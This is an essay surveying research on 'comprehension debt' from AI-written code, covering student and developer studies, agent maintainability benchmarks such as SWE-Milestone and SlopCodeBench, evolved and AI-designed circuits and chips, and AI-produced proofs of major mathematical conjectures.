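Seven students accepted the agent's edits one file at a time and averaged 78% on the questions, while six who let edits through automatically averaged 62%. Although the careful reviewers had also known more to begin with, they still scored below the chatbot group's average. The groups are very small, but the results suggest that reading code, even attentively, teaches people less than writing it.

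In the last part of the study, all the students had to add features to their game with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better despite its weaker understanding, because its members had started with more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions had been equally good, the agent group did worse. Good code can evidently make up for some of what its owners don't understand, at least in a program this small.

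In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an AI assistant able to produce full solutions. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

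The groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about debugging. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The quiz tested knowledge of a library, Trio, rather than of a program that somebody must maintain. The results are still indirectly relevant to comprehension debt, because an engineer who can't debug code that uses Trio will struggle to relearn how a system built on it works.

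Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, found no major difference in comprehension between students who used ChatGPT and students who didn't. They asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop with nearly 250 files. Students with ChatGPT scored 0.59 out of 1 for comprehension, and the others scored 0.62. Individual scores varied so widely that a study of this size could easily have missed a gap as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. The students were also changing a system that somebody else had written, so neither group knew most of the code from having written it.

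Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide large differences in how people rely on AI. They sorted the students into three groups. The eight "AI-steered" students, who let the AI plan and carry out the work, scored 0.36, about half as much as the rest, and none of them finished any task without AI. But the researchers had used comprehension results to form the groups, so part of the gap follows from the sorting. Three of the eight had also worked without AI from the start, so their low scores can't be an effect of using it in the experiment.

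These experiments support the claim that people usually understand code less well when AI writes it. They are much weaker evidence of how far a team falls behind over a year, since each one tested individuals in a single session. One way to check a real team, proposed by practitioners and included in Tavantzis and colleagues' review, is a quarterly audit that tests whether two engineers can explain each AI-written file that changes often. That comes close to measuring comprehension debt directly, though it would miss a file that rarely changes and that nobody can explain.

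### Handing repairs back to the agent

A team that doesn't understand its code can still ask an agent to fix it. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that when people can't understand the code behind a bug, they ask an AI to find the cause and fix it, then run tests to check that everything else still works.

If the tests pass, the bug is gone, but nobody has learned what caused it, and the program contains one more change that no person has studied. The next bug will be a little harder for a person to diagnose, so the team will have a little more reason to hand it over. Lyu and colleagues say this bypasses comprehension debt instead of repaying it. In their survey of 80 people who build coding agents, 53.9% rated the approach effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices covered.

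Some experimental evidence supports the first half of this loop, that people who hand over debugging learn less. Four of Shen and Tamkin's participants relied on the assistant to fix or check their code. They averaged 24% on the quiz, the lowest score for any pattern of use, and were also the slowest. Seven others, who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%. The groups are tiny, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

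The evidence for the second half of the feedback loop, in which people who understand less hand over more to AI, comes from practitioners' reports. Tavantzis and colleagues think developers who have lost track of a system probably start to depend on AI for decisions they can't evaluate, but say the loop still needs investigation.

A team may hardly notice its comprehension debt while the agent keeps succeeding. The debt depends on what people's work requires, and an agent that reliably repairs the program leaves them with less to do. The debt becomes obvious when the agent fails. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants described getting stuck in a circle, pasting an error message into the chatbot, getting new code, and then pasting in the next error. They ended up with neither a working program nor a better idea of what was wrong. An agent can also change without warning. Lyu and colleagues'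 interviewees found that a provider's update to the underlying model could alter how their agents behaved, even when the interviewees had changed nothing.

Serious failures have traditionally forced people to learn how a system works. When a live service breaks, engineers have to trace the cause quickly, often through parts they have never touched. Storey lists post-mortems, meetings where teams work out what went wrong, among the ways to rebuild shared understanding. Agents are starting to take on this work too, and the tools that Lyu and colleagues' interviewees were building included one for managing incidents.

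Suppose that at three in the morning the billing program starts charging some customers twice. An agent discovers that two attempts to collect the same payment can overlap, corrects the code, refunds the customers and writes a report before the engineers wake up. This is better for the customers, and the engineers could still learn from the report if they studied it. Two of Shen and Tamkin's participants, who generated code and then questioned the assistant about it, scored 86% on the quiz. But the engineers no longer have to understand the payment code to get the service running again, and on a busy morning they may only skim the report.

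None of these studies measured what engineers learn from an incident that an agent resolves. If they learn less, the usual warning signs may not show it. Practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review recommend tracking how long a team takes to recover from failures, because a ten-minute fix can become a four-hour investigation once nobody understands the system. But if an agent fixes the double charges in ten minutes, the recovery time stays short even if the engineers understand little about the system.

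## Whether people or AI can maintain AI-written code later

The person who has to change a program in five years may never have seen it before. That was often true when people wrote all code by hand, and newcomers managed more or less well. The comprehension experiments tested people on code they had just produced, so they don't show whether AI-written code is harder for a newcomer to change than code written by hand, or whether an agent could make the changes instead.

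### People who inherit code written with AI

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how well newcomers could extend code written with AI. In the first phase, volunteers added a feature to a Java web application of about 2,500 lines, using AI assistants if they preferred to. In the second phase, new volunteers each received one of the resulting versions at random and extended its search function without AI. Of the 151 people who finished, 95% were professional developers. Of the 75 in the second phase, 40 received code written with AI and 35 received code written without it.

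The researchers measured how long the second group took, how productive they felt, and how much of the finished code automated tests covered. They also used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that drops when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow. (CodeScene, where Borg works, developed the score.)

They found no significant difference on any of the four measures. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for the rest, but the margin of error for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Average CodeHealth was 8.49 and 8.44, and median test coverage was 70% in both groups. People rated their own productivity at 3.95 and 4.06 out of 5.

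The experiment suggests that a large penalty for inheriting AI-assisted code is unlikely, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The researchers had wanted at least 128 people in the second phase. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Nearly half of all participants also took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

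The study also dates from late 2024, before coding agents were common. GitHub Copilot was the most popular assistant, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent, so a developer had supervised every version the newcomers received. The extension was also small. The median newcomer added 80 lines or fewer, and one said the actual code changes had probably taken less than five minutes.

One participant in the first phase pushed the AI to do as much as it could and added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library. That version had the second-highest CodeHealth of the phase. CodeHealth is an average across files, so it didn't reflect that the next developer would have about five times as much code to search.

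A natural follow-up would be to have people maintain code that agents had written alone. Patel, Hou and colleagues considered this for *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), but judged it infeasible to recruit enough developers and used agents as the maintainers instead.

### Agents that inherit code from agents

Patel and colleagues started with 1,377 programming tasks from open-source projects. For each task, they deleted the bodies of the relevant functions, leaving only the names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the same tests as the human originals. An agent then attempted each remaining task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the rewritten code.

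The four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task set. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from about 45% of tasks solved to 32%. With agent code, the models' scores fell by an average of 4 points on bug fixes and 8 on tasks that reorganised existing code.

In code inherited from an earlier agent, the clearest sign that it would cause a failure was that the agent had changed how a function handled errors or unexpected input. Standard measures of messy code, such as the number of branches in a function, did not predict these failures. Suppose a billing program stops with an error if a customer has no address, and an agent rewrites it to continue with a blank one. Both versions pass the tests because no test covers a missing address. The next agent then adds a tax calculation that relies on the address, and some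 customers pay no tax.

The researchers could link only about a fifth of the failures they examined to a change of this kind, so most of the gap remains unexplained. The comparison may also favour the human code, because the projects' developers wrote the follow-on tasks and their tests while working with that code.

### How code holds up over many rounds of change

Small differences like these could matter more when an agent works on the same program for months. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 development steps, many of which depended on earlier ones. In one setup, agents started each step from a clean copy of the project's own code, and in the other they started from whatever they had produced so far.

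The score for each step was the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. Recall (*R*) was the share of the required new tests that the agent got working. Precision (*P*) was roughly the number of tests it fixed divided by the number it fixed or broke.

Agents scored above 80% when they started each step from clean code, but the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 38% when it had to build on its own work. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The steps were the same in both cases, so the accumulated code caused the difference. Agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, but they also kept breaking old ones, and the damage carried over into later steps. No model fully completed more than about 13% of the steps.

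In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents more help. In each round, one agent studied the failing tests and listed up to five requirements, and a second agent changed the code to meet them. The agents had up to 20 rounds to bring an old version of a project up to the standard of a version written, on average, 233 days later. The researchers scored each round by how much of the gap in passing tests the agents had closed, and the score was negative if fewer tests passed than at the start. They then averaged the scores and could give later rounds more weight, so that an early shortcut would lower the average if it caused trouble afterwards.

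Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight providers, and each provider's newer models always scored higher than its older ones. The gains were largest for models released in 2026. But most models broke working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

Neither of these tests shows what happens when an agent has to keep building on its own design from the start. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs from scratch and extend each one through several stages, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agents saw only the current requirements and their own existing code. One program, a tool for searching source code, has to handle only Python at first, then two more languages, and eventually another three. An agent that builds Python into every part of the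 program at the first stage will have to rework it later.

The researchers measured two kinds of decay, erosion and verbosity. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than 10 independent paths through them. A function's complexity is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its length. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240, partly by writing a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

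Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. The table compares these projects with some of the agents.

| Code from | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 43% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 48% | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 73% | 50% | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT 5.5, told to avoid clutter | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |
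| Open-source projects (average) | 34% | 19% | not tested |

OpenAI's newer model wrote much better code than its older one, while Anthropic's did slightly worse. The pass rates are low partly because each stage repeats the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. GPT 5.5 passed the tests of explicitly stated requirements at about two-thirds of the stages.

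When told to avoid clutter, GPT 5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average open-source project, but it passed fewer stages. With most models, such instructions made the code better at the start but didn't stop it from getting worse. Together with Patel and colleagues' results, this suggests that tidiness is a poor guide to whether an agent can extend a program. It also gives some support to the view that agents may not need the same qualities in code that people do. For instance, duplication is dangerous for a person who might update one copy and miss the other, but less so for an agent that reliably finds both.

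The newest models in these three studies were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which led Stripe's test, and current models would probably score higher. Nedelcu (2026) is more pessimistic about progress, arguing in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You* that developers train coding models by rewarding results they can measure immediately, while the effects of a bad design take months or years to appear. This is a real difficulty, but tests like SWE-CI cover months of a project's changes in one run, so they could supply some of the missing feedback.

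### A compiler built by 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes how 16 agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler for the programming language C almost entirely by themselves. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three families of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. The rewrite of Bun was ten times larger, but the agents on that project had an existing program to copy.

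Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set the goals and a few features of the design and left the rest to the agents. Carlini worked mostly on the tests and tools that the agents used to check their progress. This meant finding good collections of compiler tests, watching for the agents' mistakes and designing new tests to catch them.

The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, because they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new testing tool that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, a long-established compiler that people wrote, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel didn't work, the fault was in that selection, and different agents could search different files.

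Near the end, the agents began to break existing functions often when they added new ones. Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks on every change, but new features and bug fixes still often broke things that had worked. As a result, Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded. One limitation is that the compiler can't make the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on some processors small enough. Its version was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step.

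This is the pattern Deng and colleagues measured, here in a program that Carlini thought had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. It doesn't show that people would have failed where the agents did. Carlini judged the code reasonable, though well short of an expert's standard, and doesn't report that a team of engineers tried to take it over. A later model might also succeed, since earlier versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler.

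### Rebuilding instead of repairing

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) summarises a review of the agents' code by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, and one point Willison highlights is that rewriting programs and translating them between languages are becoming jobs for AI.

Some people conclude that code no longer needs to be maintainable by humans. Readable code is valuable because people find unreadable code hard to change, but an agent that can change it doesn't need a person's help. If the code gets so bad that even agents struggle with it, the owner can discard it and have them rebuild the program from the specification. At $20,000 for a compiler, rebuilding would often be cheaper than years of careful upkeep. Naur also advised discarding a dead program's text, although he wanted the new team to understand what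 it built.

The compiler is close to an ideal case for this argument because C has a published standard, people had spent decades writing tests for C compilers, and GCC could supply the right answer for cases the tests didn't cover. Few business programs have any of these.

*Undocumented behaviour.* The blog post *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* raises the problem of Hyrum's law, a rule of thumb that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it observably does, whatever its documentation promises. For example, an accounts report might rely on the order in which a program lists failed payments. A program rebuilt from the specification could list them in any order and still be correct.

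The owner could run the old and new programs side by side and compare the results, much as Carlini used GCC. This would probably catch the change in order. It would also preserve the three-day wait before retrying a card, even though nobody remembers the bank's rule. But a comparison covers only the cases that arise while both programs are running, so it might miss a rule about leap years. It also can't distinguish behaviour that somebody needs from an old mistake, so the new program may keep behaviour that nobody can explain.

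The firm can discard its billing program, but it has to keep its customers' records. Suppose the old program marked a subscription as paused by setting its next payment date to 2099. The specification includes pausing but not the 2099 date, because customers never see that date. The rebuilt program therefore doesn't recognize the paused subscriptions, and it notifies thousands of customers that their next payment is due in 2099. An agent that studied the old code would probably notice what the date meant, but then it would be rebuilding from the code as well as the specification.

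Going back to the old program can also be difficult. If the new one has recorded a week of payments in its own format, the old one may be unable to read them. TSB could not return to its former platform after its failed move, and a firm that rebuilds its software every year takes a similar risk each time. The firm can reduce the risk by keeping one record format and making every new program use it, but then somebody has to maintain that format.

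Deng and colleagues needed a specification for every step in their test. The projects' own descriptions of each change were often too vague or out of date, so the researchers had an agent work out the requirements from the finished code, and experts then checked them. The resulting specifications averaged 1,348 words for changes of about 570 lines. Owners who rely on rebuilding their programs would similarly have to work out much of the specification from the code they plan to discard.

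Passing tests doesn't guarantee that rebuilt code will behave like the original either. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, in effect a small-scale trial of rebuilding, agents rewrote missing functions from a description of what they should do. The new functions passed every existing test but still handled errors differently often enough to cause problems in later work. A specification can state what a program must do without stating how, so the blog post goes too far in arguing that a description precise enough to rule out such differences would amount to code. But somebody still has to decide what the program should do in cases such as a customer having no address.

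The blog post also points out that users have relied on the old code and it has survived real workloads, while a replacement has no such record yet, even if AI wrote both. This hardly matters for a prototype or a simple tool that stores nothing, and rebuilding may well be sensible. For a billing program, checking the replacement could easily take more work than generating it.

*Dependence on AI.* Rebuilding also requires an AI model that is available, affordable and good enough when the program fails. The model may well have improved by then, but if it cannot solve the problem, or the firm has lost access to it, people will have to repair code that nobody kept readable. Carlini's compiler could fall back on GCC when Opus 4.6 could not make the 16-bit code small enough.

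## Chips and circuits that work for reasons nobody can give

A person can read even the worst agent-written code one instruction at a time. But computers have also designed circuits in which nobody can say what each part does. The most thoroughly studied example dates from the 1990s.

### Designing a circuit by search

The amplifier in a phone mast needs its full power only briefly, but ordinary amplifiers waste a lot of energy at lower power. A Doherty amplifier wastes less by using two transistors, one of which contributes only when the signal is strong. A metal network called a combiner joins their outputs, and engineers normally assemble it from several sections, each with its own function. In *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) instead had a computer search for a design for the whole combiner.

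The researchers divided a piece of circuit board about 27 millimetres across into 15 rows of 15 squares, each of which could be metal or bare. That allows 2²²⁵ layouts, a number with 68 digits. They calculated how the combiner had to treat incoming signals from the behaviour of the transistors, and used this as the target. A standard simulator takes about 24 seconds to work out what a layout does, so the researchers simulated 77,000 random layouts and trained a neural network to predict the simulator's results. The network could score thousands of layouts within a second.

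The search used a genetic algorithm, a procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. It started with 4,000 random layouts, scored each by how closely its predicted behaviour matched the target, and kept the best ten. To fill the next generation, it spliced together rows from high-scoring layouts, flipped between 1% and 10% of the squares at random, and added some new random layouts. It repeated this up to 240 times.

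The method produced two different patterns for the same target. Zhou and colleagues checked both with the standard simulator, then built the amplifiers and measured them. At peak power, the transistors turned 74% and 76% of the electricity they drew into radio signal. At about an eighth of that power, they converted 55% and 51%, which is among the best results for amplifiers of this kind.

The score depended only on how a layout behaved, so including parts that an engineer would recognise did not in itself raise it. Zhou and colleagues can explain what the combiner has to do and why that makes the amplifier efficient. But the only explanation for why one square is metal and the next is bare is that the pattern as a whole gives the right result. Naur thought that a programmer with the theory of a program could justify each of its parts. Nobody has ever been able to do that for this combiner,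 whereas someone once could for a legacy system.

Searches sometimes find familiar designs rather than strange ones. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that several algorithms had come up with designs that inventors had already patented.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran a similar search but tested every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulator (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reconfigure at any time. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

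The circuit had to distinguish two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task couldn't be done. Each cell reacts in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

The search began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one into the chip, fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. The best of the first 50 produced a constant 5 volts for both tones. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks,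 during which Thompson worked on something else.

Thompson then investigated which cells mattered. He traced every wire that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of the circuit. Next, a program fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and released any cell whose loss made the circuit worse. Some effects were so small that Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes to judge them. In the end, 32 cells remained.

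Some of those cells had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked worse without them. Holding one of them at a constant value crippled the circuit, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that they might be affecting neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit worked across the 10°C range of temperatures that the chip had experienced during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the faster tone began to flicker. The output for the slower tone began to flicker when the chip fell to 23.5°C on a cool evening with the laboratory windows open. The best circuit scored about 7% lower on a different part of the same chip, and it also did worse on another chip of the same model.

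Thompson's explanation is that human designers have to keep things simple. Nobody could track the physics of every piece of metal and silicon in a chip while designing it, so engineers break a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another, and build up in layers. On a digital chip, for instance, they follow rules that let them treat every signal as a 0 or a 1. These restrictions make circuits understandable but rule out much of what the silicon can do. A search that selects circuits only by their final behaviour doesn't need them. Thompson's circuit was full of feedback loops, and it used cells meant for digital logic as analogue components.

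### What later tests explained

Researchers later probed the circuit, monitored its power consumption, simulated it and rebuilt it from separate chips. They found that its output changed only when the input fell from high to low. Every feedback loop settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and stayed there until the input fell, half a millisecond later for the slower tone. The output was correct within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, so the circuit had somehow registered the length of the pulse while nothing in it seemed to be happening.

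The researchers could explain most of what came next. When the pulse ended, one part of the circuit started to oscillate in a way that depended on the pulse's length, and two other parts turned that difference into a steady output. The mysterious cells lay on or beside the signal path between these parts, and interfering with the cells changed the signals' timing. But the researchers never found out what stored the length of the pulse. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit worked, so the storage had to depend on some property of the original type of chip. Their best guess was that an unidentified capacitance slowly charged or discharged.

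This comes closer than any of the software examples to a system that people cannot understand, no matter how long they study it. The researchers had a frozen copy, only 32 cells to study and a wide choice of instruments, but they still missed the central mechanism. However, their time was limited, and better instruments might reveal the one physical effect they missed.

The search had tested each candidate for only five seconds at a time, so a circuit could have passed and then misbehaved months later. The researchers could not fully explain how this circuit worked, but they judged such a failure highly unlikely because the high half of every cycle reset it to the same stable state.

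According to Salon, the researchers Bird and Layzell also used such a search to evolve a set of oscillators, and found many of them impossible to understand when analyzed later.

### Radio chips at Princeton

Engineers still design most radio chips by hand, because the parts interfere with one another in ways that are hard to predict. In Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025), the electrical engineer Kaushik Sengupta calls these chips "fundamentally handcrafted" and says the usual approach limits designs to what people can imagine. Sengupta's group, which includes Emir Ali Karahan and Zheng Liu, starts from the performance it wants and has a computer work backwards to a layout.

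Researchers have applied a method like Zhou and colleagues' to chips. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes a neural network that predicts how nearly any flat metal shape will affect radio signals, so a search can test shapes without running a slow simulation of each. The researchers used it to design an amplifier's output network, then built and measured the amplifier. It worked from 30 to 94 GHz, delivered 47 to 89 milliwatts, and was 16% to 24.7% efficient. *IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024) describes a second amplifier, which covered 23.6 to 37.3 GHz and used structures designed with the method to split and recombine its signal.

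Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes Sengupta's remark that one layout "looked more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code" than the usual symmetrical structures. It also reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Sengupta now leads a project with a grant of nearly $10 million, and its partners include the chip-design software company Cadence.

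These chips are less strange than Thompson's circuit. An engineer may have no intuition for why a pattern works, but the physics is well known, and anyone with a standard simulator can calculate what the pattern will do. Thompson's circuit failed in simulation and worked only on the real chip. A search that scores its candidates in a simulator is unlikely to find a circuit like that, because effects the simulator leaves out can't improve a candidate's score.

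### Processors designed by agents

Language-model agents design chips more conventionally. They usually write code in a hardware description language, and established tools turn it into a layout. Engineers can read that code, so these designs are more like the new version of Bun than like Thompson's circuit.

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an agent a 219-word list of requirements for a processor. In twelve hours it produced several versions of a complete design, VerCore, with layouts ready for manufacture. VerCore is roughly as fast as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described a successor that built a specialised chip for running AI models in 80 hours. The second paper acknowledged that the first agent had been weak at reasoning about architecture and timing, and that the underlying models' training data might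 have included similar open-source processors.

More ambitious designs followed in 2026. In August, the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its system had designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification written by two people. In November, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reported on Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture. In tests before manufacture, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional core. *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that people chose 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them to tune the design. On the other 15, the advantage fell to 3.83 times, so most of the advantage did not come from tuning to those ten programs.

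Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of the industry, reports that AI is also cutting the time it takes to design a commercial chip from 18–24 months to less than a year. Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed with Broadcom, reached the factory stage in about nine months.

People still decide what these chips are for, and in some projects they do much more. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes engineers guiding an agent through debugging and through the step that turns code into circuits. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all sell design agents with some claim to autonomy, but *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that older design tools still check the work of all these agents.

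Agents are also taking over some of the reviewing. In *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026), one agent approves the circuit, another reviews the layout, and a third audits the project's records but cannot change them. Each works separately, which helps, but all run on Claude Opus 5, so they may overlook the same mistakes. The simulations they rely on are a more independent check.

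### Maintaining something that nobody can edit

Engineers cannot rewrite the circuits of a finished chip as they can software. In a Cambridge dissertation on reliable electronics, Sarah Thompson (2006) pointed out that manufacturing costs also prevent chip designers from working as programmers do, by building, testing and trying again.

Maintaining a chip therefore means working around its faults until the next version. The manufacturer publishes a list of known faults, called errata, and programmers write software that avoids them. If a processor gets some divisions wrong, programmers can replace those divisions with a slower series of other operations, but first somebody has to find out which ones fail. The Voyager engineers did much the same when they moved code away from a broken memory chip that nobody could reach.

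FPGAs are an exception, because their owners can reload them. Redwood runs on one, so its designers can still correct it.

Chips are often easier to check than business software because an engineer can compare a design with a simulator that its builder did not write. VerCore's agent, for example, tested its processor against Spike, an existing program that simulates processors of the same family. Few firms have anything similar for checking their billing software. But simulators are imperfect. Zhou and colleagues' simulations predicted an efficiency above 60% at reduced power, while the finished amplifiers reached 55% and 51%.

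A finished chip also keeps working if its designer disappears, and its job tends to change less often than a program's. The billing program has to change whenever Stripe retires a parameter, but an amplifier can do the same job for as long as the radio standard lasts.

### New factories, new faults and new versions

Chip companies regularly move their designs to new manufacturing processes, which usually means redoing part of the work. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists this among the jobs Nvidia now gives to AI. Engineers who understand a design know which features they must preserve and which were only convenient for the old process, but they can't rely on that understanding with a layout produced by automated search.

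They can run the search again, though. When Thompson moved the tone detector to a new part of the chip, another 100 generations restored perfect performance, or about seven hours at five seconds per test. For hardware like this, the layout matters less than the target, the simulator or test equipment, and the search program needed to produce another one. An owner who kept all three would not need the latest AI to replace the chip. Zhou and colleagues generated all their training data in 129 hours on an ordinary desktop processor.

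Diagnosing a new fault is harder without a theory of the design. If a conventional combiner starts to lose power, an engineer can suspect the section that does the failing job, but a grid of metal squares has no such sections. The engineer could simulate damage to each of the 225 squares and look for a result that matches the symptoms. At 24 seconds per simulation, this would take an hour and a half. That works for one damaged square on a small board, but the number of possible faults grows far too quickly for it to work on a processor.

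An agent-designed processor is at least written in code that engineers can study, but qualified engineers can be hard to hire. Huxiu reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies have trouble recruiting people who know the advanced design tools. Krishna and colleagues plan to publish VerCore's code, so a future team could build a faster version from it. As with agent-written software, though, the team would not find the reasons for the agent's decisions unless the agent had recorded them.

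## Scientific results and pipelines that people cannot follow

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is roughly that every polynomial map of a certain kind has a polynomial inverse. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 had found a counterexample 216 characters long.

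The result was that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The argument was a short calculation that anyone with the right software could repeat. The pipeline, or the process behind the finding, was the work that led Fable 5 to its formula, including whatever it tried and threw away. In other sciences, a pipeline also includes the choice of data, the code that analyses it and often thousands of steps by agents. People can understand a result without understanding the argument or the pipeline. This hardly mattered for the Jacobian counterexample, because the formula was easy to check.

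### A disproof that experts believed before reading it

Linear programming is the mathematics of choosing the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a given fleet. The permitted plans form a polyhedron, usually in far more than three dimensions. The simplex method, the classic way to find the best plan, moves along the polyhedron's edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short route always exists between any two corners, with the number of edges bounded by a fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions.

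On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a disproof by one of its models. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports not having looked at the proof but believing it because it has a certificate from Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms.

Huiberts could still draw a new conclusion from the disproof, because doing so required knowing only its result and an earlier one, not understanding the proof. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that the simplex method runs in polynomial time if it slightly perturbs the limits of the problem. The disproof means that the textbook version doesn't always run in polynomial time, so perturbation provably speeds the method up.

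The smallest counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, a figure Huiberts got by asking an AI, so nobody will ever inspect the counterexample itself. Huiberts thinks the result has little practical relevance, mainly because real simplex programs use many tricks that the conjecture does not cover.

Experts can study the 57-page argument, though. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) was especially happy to see it, having run an open online project in 2010 to try to settle the question. Kalai reports that experts were soon discussing OpenAI's results by email, and that one of them, Jesús De Loera, is planning an online seminar to study them.

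### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, after months of work with Claude, Alpöge released a proof that consisted only of 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at 60,000 pages.

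The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics in Lean.) The statement left other mathematicians to explain the proof's new ideas.

Three months earlier, Tao (2026) had warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. The Riemann proof fitted that description when it appeared. McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community, in *After the heroes* as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had guided the work but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

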